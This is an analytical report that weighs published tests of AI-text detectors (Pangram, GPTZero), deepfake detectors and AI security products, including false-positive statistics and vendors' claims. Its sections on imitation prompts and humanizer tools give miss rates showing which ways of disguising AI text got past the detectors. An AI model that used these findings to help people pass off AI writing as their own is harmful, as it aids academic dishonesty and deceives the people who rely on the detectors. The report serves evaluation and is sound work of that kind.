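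All three detectors caught nearly every plain AI text, so they should work well against people who don't try to hide their use of AI. But the imitations also took little effort. A student could paste five old essays into a chatbot and ask for a sixth, although an ordinary student's style may be harder for a model to imitate than a famous blogger's.

Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to catch, perhaps because scientists' prose is standardized. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini generated. The sample is small, so its true miss rate on these texts could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

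Epoch AI tested only this one way of disguising AI text, not paraphrasing tools or editing by hand. It used Pangram and GPTZero through their ordinary APIs, and Originality.ai through a subscription on its website. It names no outside sponsor.

### What a clean result can show

Pangram and GPTZero made no false flags on Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but this doesn't mean that they never make any. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of human texts, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent texts is

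(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*fn*).

The chance of seeing no false positives in *n* human-written texts drops to 5% when the false positive rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. A tester who sees none can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a detector wrongly flags none of 495 human texts, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), 60 times the rate Pangram claims. A detector that wrongly flagged one human text in 200 would have about an 8% chance of getting through Epoch AI's test without a mistake. To confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester would need to check about 30,000 human texts without a false positive.

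The 0.6% limit assumes that the passages are independent, but Epoch AI took five from each author. If a detector that misjudges one passage by an author tends to misjudge the others too, the test is closer to 99 independent trials than 495, and the limit rises to 3%.

*Synthetic Sources* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a public benchmark, and neither detector flagged any as AI-generated. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran a much larger test in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, using Pangram on 5,000 abstracts that PNAS, a leading science journal, published between 2009 and 2018.

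| Test | Human texts | Pangram's false flags | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–2015 | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold of 0.5 | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 | 1 | 0.11% |

Together, these tests found one false flag in 7,993 texts. That fits Pangram's claim of 1 in 10,000 well, but it would also fit a rate about seven times higher. The combined figure is rough because the tests used different versions of Pangram and different kinds of writing.

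A bigger worry is that some of the test passages may have been in Pangram's training data, labeled as human. Nearly all of them were public. Emi and Spero built the training set from human documents written in 2021 or earlier to be sure that no chatbot wrote them, and testers pick old texts for the same reason. A detector should classify passages from its training data more accurately than a new essay.

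Private documents from before ChatGPT make a better test. Isley and colleagues ran Pangram and GPTZero on thousands of admissions essays that applicants to a policy program submitted from 2020 to 2022. Pangram labeled at least one essay as AI for 0.3% of applicants, and GPTZero did so with high confidence for 0.8%. GPTZero had given the researchers free access, but Pangram did better on this measure.

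Applicants submitted five essays each, so a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would have affected about 0.05% of applicants. Pangram flagged around six times that share. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so a few late applicants might have used it, but the rates for 2020 and 2021 were also well above 0.05%. Pangram's false positive rate on these essays was therefore probably several times its advertised average, though still very low.

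The results were much worse when Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" verdicts, which label a text as partly AI-written. Pangram then flagged 6.3% of applicants in 2020, 7.2% in 2021 and 11.9% in 2022. At its loosest setting, GPTZero flagged between 4.7% and 6.8%. A school that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating would falsely accuse far more students than the low advertised rates suggest.

Text preparation can also change a detector's result. Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and stray formatting marks from their files and checked that the applicants' words stayed the same. This cleaning changed the labels of 1,015 essays, or 2.7%, including 865 that went from AI to not AI.

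### Rewritten and edited text

Many people who use AI start with something they wrote themselves. Nakajima and Mizuno imitated this by having 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite published abstracts. Each model reduced an abstract to a list of key points and then wrote a new abstract from the list. The researchers then sent 400 rewrites from each model to Pangram through its API.

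Pangram missed about a third of the rewrites overall, including 6.5% of those by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that anyone can download. Nakajima and Mizuno counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram called it fully human, so a stricter count would have given a higher miss rate. The same version of Pangram, 3.3.2, had caught every one of Epoch AI's plain texts, so a detector can evidently be almost perfect on text that AI writes from scratch but mediocre on text that AI rewrites.

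The miss rate also varied by subject. Pangram missed 45% of rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. Text from newer models was not consistently harder to detect.

To find out why some models' rewrites are so much harder to detect, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. They then trained detectors only on rewrites by earlier models from the same company, which is closer to a seller's position on the day a new model comes out. These detectors still caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of 20 models, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer.

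Those two models also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Nakajima and Mizuno measured this by comparing how often each word appeared in the models' rewrites. Across all pairs of models, the more the vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one model did on the other. This doesn't prove that vocabulary is the cause, but comparing vocabularies could give sellers an early sign that their product will miss a new model's text.

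Training on more models helps, but it has drawbacks. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 of their detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 12% of human abstracts. (If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, it would have been 21%.) A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

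Pangram retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026. Its current product may do better on Muse-Glimmer, but nobody can tell from the old results. An accuracy figure is useful only if the seller also states which version of the detector it tested, on which models and when.

Karr and colleagues tested lighter changes by asking Google's Gemini 3 Flash to make each of 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology "sound better and more human-like". Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively.

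These flags are correct if a school bans all use of AI, but wrong if it lets students polish their own work with it. Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors penalize acceptable editing. That seems a little strong, because they invited the model to rewrite sentences, and a request to fix only the grammar might have set off fewer flags. But their results do show that a flag can't distinguish a student who had AI polish her essay from one who had AI write it. Pangram flagged 97% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from the full article, so it would probably flag both students' essays.

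Many of the flags that Karr and colleagues report on recent abstracts were probably correct. Pangram flagged 15% of the unedited abstracts from 2023–2025 and GPTZero flagged 9%, which Karr and colleagues call inconsistent with the sellers' claims of less than 1%. But researchers may have used AI to write some of these abstracts, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere. Neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013–2015 in any of the four fields, yet Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. Theologians' writing is unlikely to have changed that much in ten years without AI.

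Pangram gave Karr and colleagues free access to its API, but this doesn't seem to have biased their assessment in its favor.

### Text from humanizers

Detectors vary widely in how well they catch AI text disguised by tools called humanizers. Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI texts through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Depending on the kind of text, Pangram missed at most 5%, Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. Akinode cites a University of Maryland test in which Pangram was 99.3% accurate on humanized and paraphrased text.

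A year later, Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI. Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of the AI texts it rewrote. The two studies used different texts and different versions of Pangram, but the humanizer is the most obvious explanation for such a large gap. A claim that a detector is "robust to humanizers" therefore applies only to the humanizers tested, and a student who wants to cheat can try several.

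Rewriting text to evade detectors may make it worse. One of StealthGPT's rewritten news stories attributes the result of a Senate vote to "a recent court loss" that the original never mentioned. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether Undetectable AI's abstracts still made sense, so some might have passed the detectors without fooling a reader.

Undetectable AI profits both from detecting AI text and from helping customers evade detection. According to Karr and colleagues, it advertises its detector as more than 99% accurate and offers customers a refund if a detector flags their humanized text.

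### Where the tests are thin

None of the 2025 and 2026 tests described here included Turnitin, although its detector had processed 38.5 million submissions within weeks of its launch. The results for Pangram and GPTZero don't show how accurate Turnitin is, because detectors differ so much. A school that uses Turnitin has little evidence of the detector's accuracy except the company's own figure.

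Tests on real student work are also scarce. Do mentions a study that found no false positives in 160 genuine student assignments, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9%. Isley and colleagues used applicants' essays, which are closer to schoolwork than novels or journal abstracts are. They could measure false positives but not misses, because they didn't know which later applicants had used AI.

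The evidence on people writing in a second language has improved since Liang and colleagues' study. Isley and colleagues found no sign that detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English exam, more often than other applicants. There were so few false flags that the study could have missed a modest difference, but not one as large as Liang and colleagues found. However, applicants to a competitive master's program have months to polish their essays, while TOEFL candidates write under a time limit. A student with weaker English who writes an essay in class may therefore still be at greater risk than these results suggest.

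There is even less evidence for languages other than English. Isley and colleagues, Karr and colleagues, and Nakajima and Mizuno all worked with English texts. Turnitin announced in May that it had improved its Spanish detector "while minimizing false positives", but the company uses a separate model for Spanish, so a good result in English is weak evidence for that claim.

AI-text detectors are known to be less accurate on very short texts. Jabarian and Imas tested about 160 human passages of fewer than 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of them and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the kind of text, and Originality.ai returned no score for some. GPTZero missed 44% of the short news items by Claude Opus 4 and Pangram missed 22%, but these percentages imply only nine such items.

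Some of the short AI texts were also odd. One example that Jabarian and Imas print is just Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write an offensive joke, which hardly anyone would mistake for a human's blog post. Pangram has since stopped scoring texts of fewer than 50 words, which is sensible because short texts limit every detector's accuracy.

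## How accurate deepfake detectors are

Deepfake detectors have a weaker public record than AI-text detectors. Several makers claim their products are more than 98% or 99% accurate. But *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial image detectors on political pictures from social media, and four scored below 65%. The best products did much better, but the tests that name products include so few genuine images that they provide little evidence about false alarms.

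### Why laboratory scores fall

A detector learns the features that best separate real examples from fake ones in its training data, and many of those features depend on the software that made the fakes. Many image generators enlarge a small picture in steps, which can leave a faint regular pattern in the pixels. A face swap may leave a seam where the new face meets the original photograph. A detector trained on one of these traces may miss a fake that contains only the other.

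In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) tested three free AI classifiers on fakes from several generators. One classifier, DecopyAI, caught all 10 faces from the generator StyleGAN3 but only 1 of 10 from StarGAN2, which belongs to the same broad family. All three classifiers missed all 10 images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. DecopyAI gave the HeyGen images an average 0.05% chance of being fake, so its users would have had no hint that anything was wrong.

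Traces can also disappear as a fake circulates. Many of them lie in fine detail, which social media sites discard when they shrink and compress an image.

Laboratory collections may also contain accidental clues to which images are fake. If researchers saved their real photos as compressed files but not their fakes, a detector could score almost perfectly just by recognizing compression. That clue would be useless on a site that compresses every image. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found this kind of shortcut behind apparently high accuracy.

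Further compression may do little extra damage. When Lin and colleagues blurred, rotated or recompressed images that had already been on social media, most academic detectors' scores changed by less than 10%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the images had already lost whatever such processing removes. But many of these detectors were not much better than chance to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall.

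### Fakes that circulated in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these tests on circulated material, is now about two years old. It used 2,036 videos, 1,820 audio recordings and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. Most of the researchers worked at TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that ran a free detection service. Their labelers traced items to original sources or fact-checks where they could, and otherwise looked for signs of AI.

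Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source detectors for each medium and compared the results with the detectors' performance on older, mostly laboratory-made collections. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Medium | Average AUC on the older collections | Average AUC on the 2024 material |
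|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Chandra and colleagues describe these as falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video scores they report imply a fall of about 41%. All these percentages understate the decline, because a detector that guesses at random still scores 0.5. The image detectors lost more than 90% of their advantage over guessing.

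Commercial products did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 models from seven organizations, none of which saw the test data beforehand. The most accurate model for each medium had these results:

| Medium | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Fakes missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | about 21% | 23% | 78% |
| Audio | about 7% | 16% | 89% |
| Images | about 4% | 21% | 86% |

The false positive rates are estimates from the other figures, since Chandra and colleagues don't report them for commercial models. The audio result probably overstates accuracy, because commercial detectors helped determine some of the labels they were scored against. When labelers couldn't settle a recording from its sources, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

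In other ways the test was harder than everyday use, because people tend to submit items they can't judge themselves. Chandra and colleagues say the products are less accurate than human analysts, whose accuracy they put at 90% or more. But that figure comes from how often the labelers, who had time to look up sources, agreed with one another.

Training data seems to explain much of the products' advantage. Chandra and colleagues trained the open-source models on 60% of the new collection and tested them on the rest. The best audio model reached 86% accuracy and the best video model reached 75%, each only three points below the best product of its kind. A vendor's lead may therefore last only as long as it keeps collecting new fakes.

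A buyer in 2025 could not use these results to choose a product, because the seven organizations' contracts with TrueMedia.org required Chandra and colleagues to keep each one's scores anonymous. The organizations included Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop.

### Political deepfakes

Lin and colleagues at Purdue University, who had funding from the US National Science Foundation, did name the products they tested. In September 2025 they ran them on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which Purdue researchers help run. They state that 214 of the images were fake and 18 real, but their results fit 200 fake and 32 real. The counts below follow from the accuracy and miss rates they report.

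| Product | Fake images missed, of 200 | Genuine images flagged, of 32 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 11 (6%) | 4 | 94% |
| Is It AI | 24 (12%) | 0 | 90% |
| AI or Not | 24 (12%) | 1 | 89% |
| Hive | 37 (19%) | 1 | 84% |
| Winston | 87 (44%) | 2 | 62% |
| Deepfake Detector | 117 (59%) | 0 | 50% |

(Reality Defender and Is It AI each seem to have scored one image fewer than the rest.)

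Hive's AUC was 0.94, which means that it usually gave fakes higher scores than genuine images. Its accuracy was only 84%, though, and a program that called every image in this set fake would be 86% accurate. Incode, a product for identity checks that rejects images without a clear face, was 91% accurate on the images it accepted, but its AUC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing.

Video was harder. Hive missed 93 of 141 fake videos and flagged 3 of 32 genuine ones, while AI or Not missed only 24 fakes but flagged 19 genuine videos. In Lin and colleagues' tables, the "false acceptance rate" is the share of fakes that a product accepts as real, but they write that Hive's 66% rate suggests a tendency to call real videos fake. A newsroom that relied on that sentence would prepare for false alarms, when Hive's more common error was missing fakes.

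Some of the misses may not be errors by the products. Lin and colleagues counted memes, cartoons and Photoshopped pictures as fake, so when a product correctly found no AI in a Photoshopped picture, they counted the result as a miss. This is a reasonable way to test whether software can tell if a picture is authentic, but a harsh way to test software sold to recognize AI.

General-purpose AI models were surprisingly competitive with specialized products. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.97 on images, about the same as the best specialized product, and 0.85 on videos, compared with 0.78 for the best product. Lin and colleagues think paid models may benefit from looking things up online. A model might also notice that a scene involving a famous politician is implausible. Neither ability would help much with a private call from someone posing as a company's finance chief.

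Some government-funded detectors also performed poorly. Lin and colleagues tested three detectors from a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and each missed more than 80% of the fake images. One was trained on the output of a single older generator, and the program had ended by the time of the test. McConvey (2025) reports in *Advanced deepfake defenses mustering in India, US, South Korea* that researchers from CSIRO, Australia's government science agency, and a South Korean university tested 16 detectors and found them "sorely wanting".

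### One hundred hard images

In July 2026 Deshmukh and colleagues, academics in Portugal and India, published a test of 36 systems on 79 fake images and 21 genuine ones. They deliberately chose difficult fakes. Some were ordinary photographs in which AI had changed one small area, and others were selfies with only the face replaced. Most of the 100 images were also tiny, at most 256 pixels on the longer side.

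Calling every item fake would be 79% accurate in this test, so Deshmukh and colleagues ranked the systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC runs from −1 to 1, is 0 for guessing, and is high only if a system does well on both fake and genuine items. One open-source detector was 81% accurate even though it flagged 19 of the 21 genuine images as fake.

| System | Type | Fakes missed, of 79 | Genuine images flagged, of 21 | AUC | MCC |
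|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 13 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Gemini | General AI model | 38 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 51 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General AI model | 51 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Hive | Commercial | 55 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 59 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| DRCT | Open-source | 51 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

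(Neural Defend gave no verdict on one fake.)

The median MCC was 0.32 for the five commercial products, 0.20 for seven general AI models and 0.06 for 24 open-source detectors. The specialized commercial products therefore did better on average, but three of the five missed most of the fakes.

Much of the problem for TruthScan and Hive was the threshold. Both usually gave fakes higher scores than genuine images, but most of the fakes still scored below 0.5, the threshold Deshmukh and colleagues used for every system. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but would probably also have caused some false alarms.

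Hive missed 19% of the fake images in the Purdue test and 70% in this one. The two tests may have used different versions of Hive and handled its scores differently, but the choice of images probably explains much of the gap.

A test with 21 genuine images can't measure false positive rates precisely, since each mistake moves the rate by almost five percentage points. Neural Defend's three false flags are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 36%. The products that flagged none could still have a rate of up to about 13%. So the test can't show whether Neural Defend raises more or fewer false alarms than Hive.

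The test gives stronger evidence about misses. Neural Defend missed one image and Reality Defender missed 13, a gap that is unlikely to be luck, at least for images like these. But Deshmukh and colleagues picked the images by hand, some generators supplied only one or two, and each system was run only once. They describe the set as a stress test, not an estimate of accuracy in everyday use.

Neural Defend's good result also does not show that its threat claims are accurate. In a conference profile published by Finovate (2025), the company puts AI-generated financial fraud at $10.5 trillion worldwide, about 500 times all the online crime losses people reported to the FBI in 2025.

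### A study that changed in the retelling

Rettinger and colleagues, at University College Dublin, tested six tools, all free. Three were the AI classifiers that missed every HeyGen image. The other three were forensic tools, which highlight oddities such as uneven compression and leave the verdict to the user. Two investigators with law enforcement experience ran the tests.

| Tool | Type | Fakes missed | Genuine images flagged | Accuracy |
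|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | Forensic | 11 of 63 | 11 of 37 | 78% |
| FotoForensics | Forensic | 10 of 63 | 16 of 37 | 74% |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic | 8 of 63 | 23 of 37 | 69% |
| FaceOnLive | AI classifier | 27 of 90 | 5 of 60 | 79% |
| Bitmind | AI classifier | 43 of 90 | 5 of 60 | 68% |
| DecopyAI | AI classifier | 47 of 90 | 4 of 60 | 66% |

The forensic tools led users to suspect many genuine images, because ordinary resizing and compression can look like tampering. The classifiers rarely flagged genuine images but missed 30% to 52% of the fakes.

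According to Adaptive Security's blog post *How to Evaluate Deepfake Detection Tools* (2026), Rettinger and colleagues found that "vendor-claimed" accuracy of 92% to 98% drops to between 56% and 79% in real-world conditions, and to between 44% and 52% on small images.

Most of this is wrong. Rettinger and colleagues report no accuracy claims by vendors, so their study can't show a drop from 92–98%. The least accurate tool scored 66%, not 56%. The figures for small images are the shares of 54 small fakes that the classifiers caught. They exclude genuine images, which the classifiers usually got right. The link to size is also uncertain, since DecopyAI caught a smaller share of medium-sized fakes than of small ones.

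Adaptive Security, which sells training that teaches employees to recognize scams, suggests in its post that trained employees can catch what the tools miss. It cites the study's figure of 94% human accuracy, which came from one professional investigator who judged 150 images, not the 250 the company reports. The investigator knew the task was to find fakes and spent an average of 43 seconds on each image. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well an accountant would spot a fake on a video call with no reason to expect one.

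In a later conference version of their paper, Rettinger and colleagues recommend the tools for a first look at an image but not as standalone evidence.

### How vendors use the tests

Low scores for existing detectors help companies that sell alternatives. In the payment model described earlier, these scores lower *e*, the share of losses that buyers expect a rival's product to prevent. But a detector company that quotes them also gives buyers a reason to doubt its own product, so it needs a better score for itself. A training company can instead tell buyers not to rely on detectors.

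Ceartas' *Measuring Deepfake Detection Accuracy* (2025) shows how a vendor can alter the comparison in a good test. The post reuses results from Chandra and colleagues, adds a product called Compass Vision, and names it the best image detector, with 86.7% accuracy against 82% for the best commercial rival. But Chandra and colleagues also report a commercial image model with 86% accuracy, only 0.7 percentage points below Compass Vision.

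The post also gives an "open-source average" for each medium, but the video and image rows each come from a single model, and the image model flagged nearly everything as fake.

Some vendors write their own tests. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, published a benchmark of deepfake detectors in 2025. The vendor of such a benchmark chooses the fakes, the competing detectors and the threshold, and the results from Hive show how much such choices can change a score. A vendor's benchmark can still be sound, and a company that sees many attempted frauds may know which fakes matter.

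Researchers also repeat vendors' figures. Chandra and colleagues open their paper with a vendor's claim that deepfakes detected in fraud had quadrupled in a year. Readers may trust the claim more because it appears beside a careful test of detectors, although the test provides no evidence for it.

### Why the record is thinner than for text

Reality Defender and Hive are the only named products that both Lin and colleagues and Deshmukh and colleagues tested on images. Across the two tests, Reality Defender wrongly flagged six of 53 genuine images and Hive wrongly flagged one. None of the deepfake detectors in these tests has a public record close to that of Pangram's text detector, which wrongly flagged one of the 7,993 human texts it was tested on.

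The difference comes partly from cost and access. Chandra and colleagues couldn't afford to run every commercial model on their whole collection, and contracts kept them from naming the products. Some products also reject items without a clear face, which makes their scores hard to compare.

Labeling is also harder. A tester can assume a person wrote an essay dated 2015, but someone has to investigate each disputed picture from social media, and experts may still disagree about whether it is real.

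None of this fully explains why the tests include so few genuine images. Millions of photographs survive from 2005, and none of them can have come from an AI image generator. Testers could compress several thousand old photographs as social media sites do and count how many the detectors flag as fake. This wouldn't cover new cameras or editing software, but it would measure false positives far better than 21 or 32 images can.

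The evidence is thinnest for phone calls. The only audio results here are the anonymous ones from 2024, and the recordings in that test came largely from social media. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls a day, 10 of them fake, and its detector matches the best audio model in that test. It would catch about eight of the fake calls and wrongly flag about 700 genuine ones. A detector built for phone calls might do much better, but the bank would need a test on calls like its own to know.

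## Whether AI security products do what is claimed

Vendors of AI security products often argue that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed", so only defenders who also use AI can keep up. Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech), who had criticized the 80% ransomware figure, rejects both claims in *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 essay on his own site. He says that attackers automated much of their work long before generative AI, and that faster detection won't fix the main reasons their attacks on companies succeed.

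### How fast attackers move

For decades, some attacks have run at machine speed. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected about a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable computer within ten minutes. Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, says it could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

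Vendors usually make a narrower claim, which these examples don't fully answer. In a typical ransomware attack on a company, automated tools may get the intruder onto one computer, but a person then searches it for passwords and works toward the machines that control the network. Vendors warn that AI will automate this stage. Hutchins replies that an ordinary script could probably do it already, and that attackers haven't bothered to write one because they succeed often enough by hand. He has spent over a decade studying criminals' systems, so his view deserves weight, but he gives no figures to support it.

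CrowdStrike tracks the manual stage by breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first foothold to another computer or to more powerful access. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The company calls the average 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a drop of about 40%, from about 48 minutes. It also reports that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their activity by 89%, and it presents AI as the cause of the faster breakouts.

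The two figures don't establish that cause. Hutchins points to CrowdStrike's own graph, in which breakout times fall steadily from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so something else must have started the decline. But the graph shows yearly averages beginning in 2021, so only the first drop, from 2021 to 2022, came before ChatGPT. AI may still have contributed to the later ones.

The 89% figure describes how active certain groups were, not how many attacks depended on AI. It could rise because these groups attacked more often, or because more groups started using AI. CrowdStrike's examples also fit the 29-minute breakout figure poorly, because that figure is an average for criminals and two of the three groups CrowdStrike names work for Russia and North Korea. The third, a criminal group called Punk Spider, used AI-written scripts to steal passwords faster, which could shorten a breakout.

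Better defenses can lower the average too, because an intruder who never leaves the first computer has no breakout time. If five intruders need 20 minutes and five need 76, the average is 48 minutes. If defenders learn to stop four of the slower ones before they spread, the average for the remaining six is 29 minutes, although no intruder has become faster.

Some of Hutchins's evidence is already dated. He estimated that an attacker using Mythos Preview would pay $8,000 to $42,000 for each successful takeover of the UK AI Security Institute's undefended test network. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over a better-secured one for a median of $168. Its runs took many hours, though, so a cheap AI attack isn't necessarily fast. Those hours cover a whole takeover, so they can't be compared with a 29-minute breakout. Hutchins looked for a reliable comparison of breakout times for AI and human intruders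 and found none.

### Thirty minutes against twenty-nine

Even if AI is making attackers faster, a faster alarm may not stop them. After a security team confirms an alarm, someone still has to cut off the affected computers and lock the stolen accounts, and managers may want to discuss it first. Hutchins gives the example of a company that needs 30 minutes for these steps. An intruder who takes 29 minutes to reach a second computer will get there before the company has finished, even if AI raises and confirms the alarm instantly.

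The result depends on how long containment takes. The table assumes that a human analyst needs 20 minutes to check an alarm and an AI system needs none.

| Time to contain the intruder | Total with a human check | Total with an instant AI check | Against a 29-minute intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 30 minutes | Too late either way |
| 15 minutes | 35 minutes | 15 minutes | Only the AI check is fast enough |
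| 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 minutes | In time either way |

This supports the sellers where containment is fairly quick. They also have a partial reply for the slowest company, because 29 minutes is only an average and an instant check would still let that company stop intruders who need between 30 and 50 minutes. Hutchins agrees that any gain in speed at this step lowers attackers' success rate, as long as accuracy doesn't suffer.

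An AI system that sorted alerts correctly could save far more than 20 minutes in a company where alerts wait for hours before anyone reads them. Hutchins says such backlogs are common because companies switch on every possible alert and swamp their analysts. He considers many AI systems for sorting alerts unreliable but gives no error rates.

Companies can also save time without generative AI. Hutchins recommends that software automatically isolate a computer when it detects activity that is almost never innocent, such as an attempt to copy passwords from its memory. Nearly every product that monitors individual computers can already do this. Better still, a Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps the passwords where an intruder can't get them, however fast the intruder is.

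When an alarm is false, automatic isolation cuts off an employee who has done nothing wrong. A company can therefore use it only for alarms that are rarely false, and vendors' claims about speed are of little use without their false alarm rates.

### What MITRE found, and who left

MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs one of the best-known tests of security products, with backing from the US Department of Defense. Its staff imitate real hacking groups on a test network and record what each product detects or blocks. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes the 2025 round, in which MITRE imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda.

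One part of that round contained only harmless activity, and products from three of the 11 participating vendors (Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos) blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another part, in which the attacker tampered with the system that handles logins, because the attacker's actions were too hard to tell from an administrator's, a difficulty that products also face on real networks.

The number of alerts also varied, from a handful per staged attack for CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET to hundreds for Sophos and Trend Micro. Forrester says the products with fewer alerts didn't necessarily detect less, because they grouped related alerts into one case. This grouping helps an overworked team whether or not the attacker uses AI.

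False alarms were a bigger problem in 2024. William Booth, who runs the MITRE evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates. If the two rates can be compared directly, those products did worse than software that raised alarms at random.

MITRE does not rank the products it tests, so vendors can choose how to present their results. According to Techzine, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score in 2023, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft counted differently and also reported 100% coverage. Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warned in SecurityWeek that a vendor claiming 100% has probably shown only the results that suit it, used unrealistic settings, or treated the test as a contest.

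Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that the number of vendors taking part in the MITRE evaluations fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on September 12, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

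All three said they would rather spend the effort elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks (2025) used the same announcement to advertise its 100% detection in the previous two rounds. That record may be a reason to leave, because a vendor with a perfect score can only equal it or do worse. But both Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft have entered other outside tests.

MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, conceded that his team may have made the 2025 test too hard. MITRE (2025) promised more dialogue with vendors for the 2026 round. This may improve the test, but MITRE also has a reason to make the test easier, because it needs vendors to volunteer.

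### What antivirus testers found

AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing company, publishes more precise counts. In AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), its staff exposed 16 products to 200 online attacks, such as malicious web addresses, and to 1,000 recent samples of malware. They also checked for false alarms. Seven of the products show the range of results:

| Product | Online attacks stopped, of 200 | False alarms in that test | Malware samples stopped, of 1,000 | False alarms on uncommon or non-business files |
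|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 200 | 2 | 995 | 0–5 |
| Elastic | 200 | 6 | 1,000 | 31–65 |
| Microsoft | 198 | 0 | 993 | 0–5 |
| CrowdStrike | 197 | 2 | 997 | 16–30 |
| ManageEngine | 196 | 16 | 996 | 31–65 |
| Sophos | 195 | 1 | 966 | 16–30 |
| SenseOn | 191 | 1 | 982 | 6–15 |

(Sophos left two more of the 200 attacks for the user to decide.)

All 16 products stopped at least 95% of the attacks in each test, and none raised a false alarm on common business software. These are good results, much better than most deepfake detectors achieve. Small differences between products mean little, since one that missed three of 200 attacks may just have been unluckier than one that missed none.

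The leading products differ more clearly in their false alarms. Elastic stopped everything in both tests but raised at least 31 false alarms on uncommon or non-business files, while Bitdefender stopped almost as much with at most five. That difference should matter to a company that writes its own software. AV-Comparatives doesn't report in this factsheet how many harmless files it used, so the counts can't be converted into false positive rates.

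The vendors also chose their own settings. CrowdStrike, for example, set its protection to the maximum, "Extra Aggressive". AV-Comparatives makes vendors keep the same settings all year, so they can't use strict settings to catch malware and lenient ones to avoid false alarms. But companies that keep the default settings can't expect the published results. Hutchins says many companies leave their products on the default rules, and some business products come with all their protection switched off.

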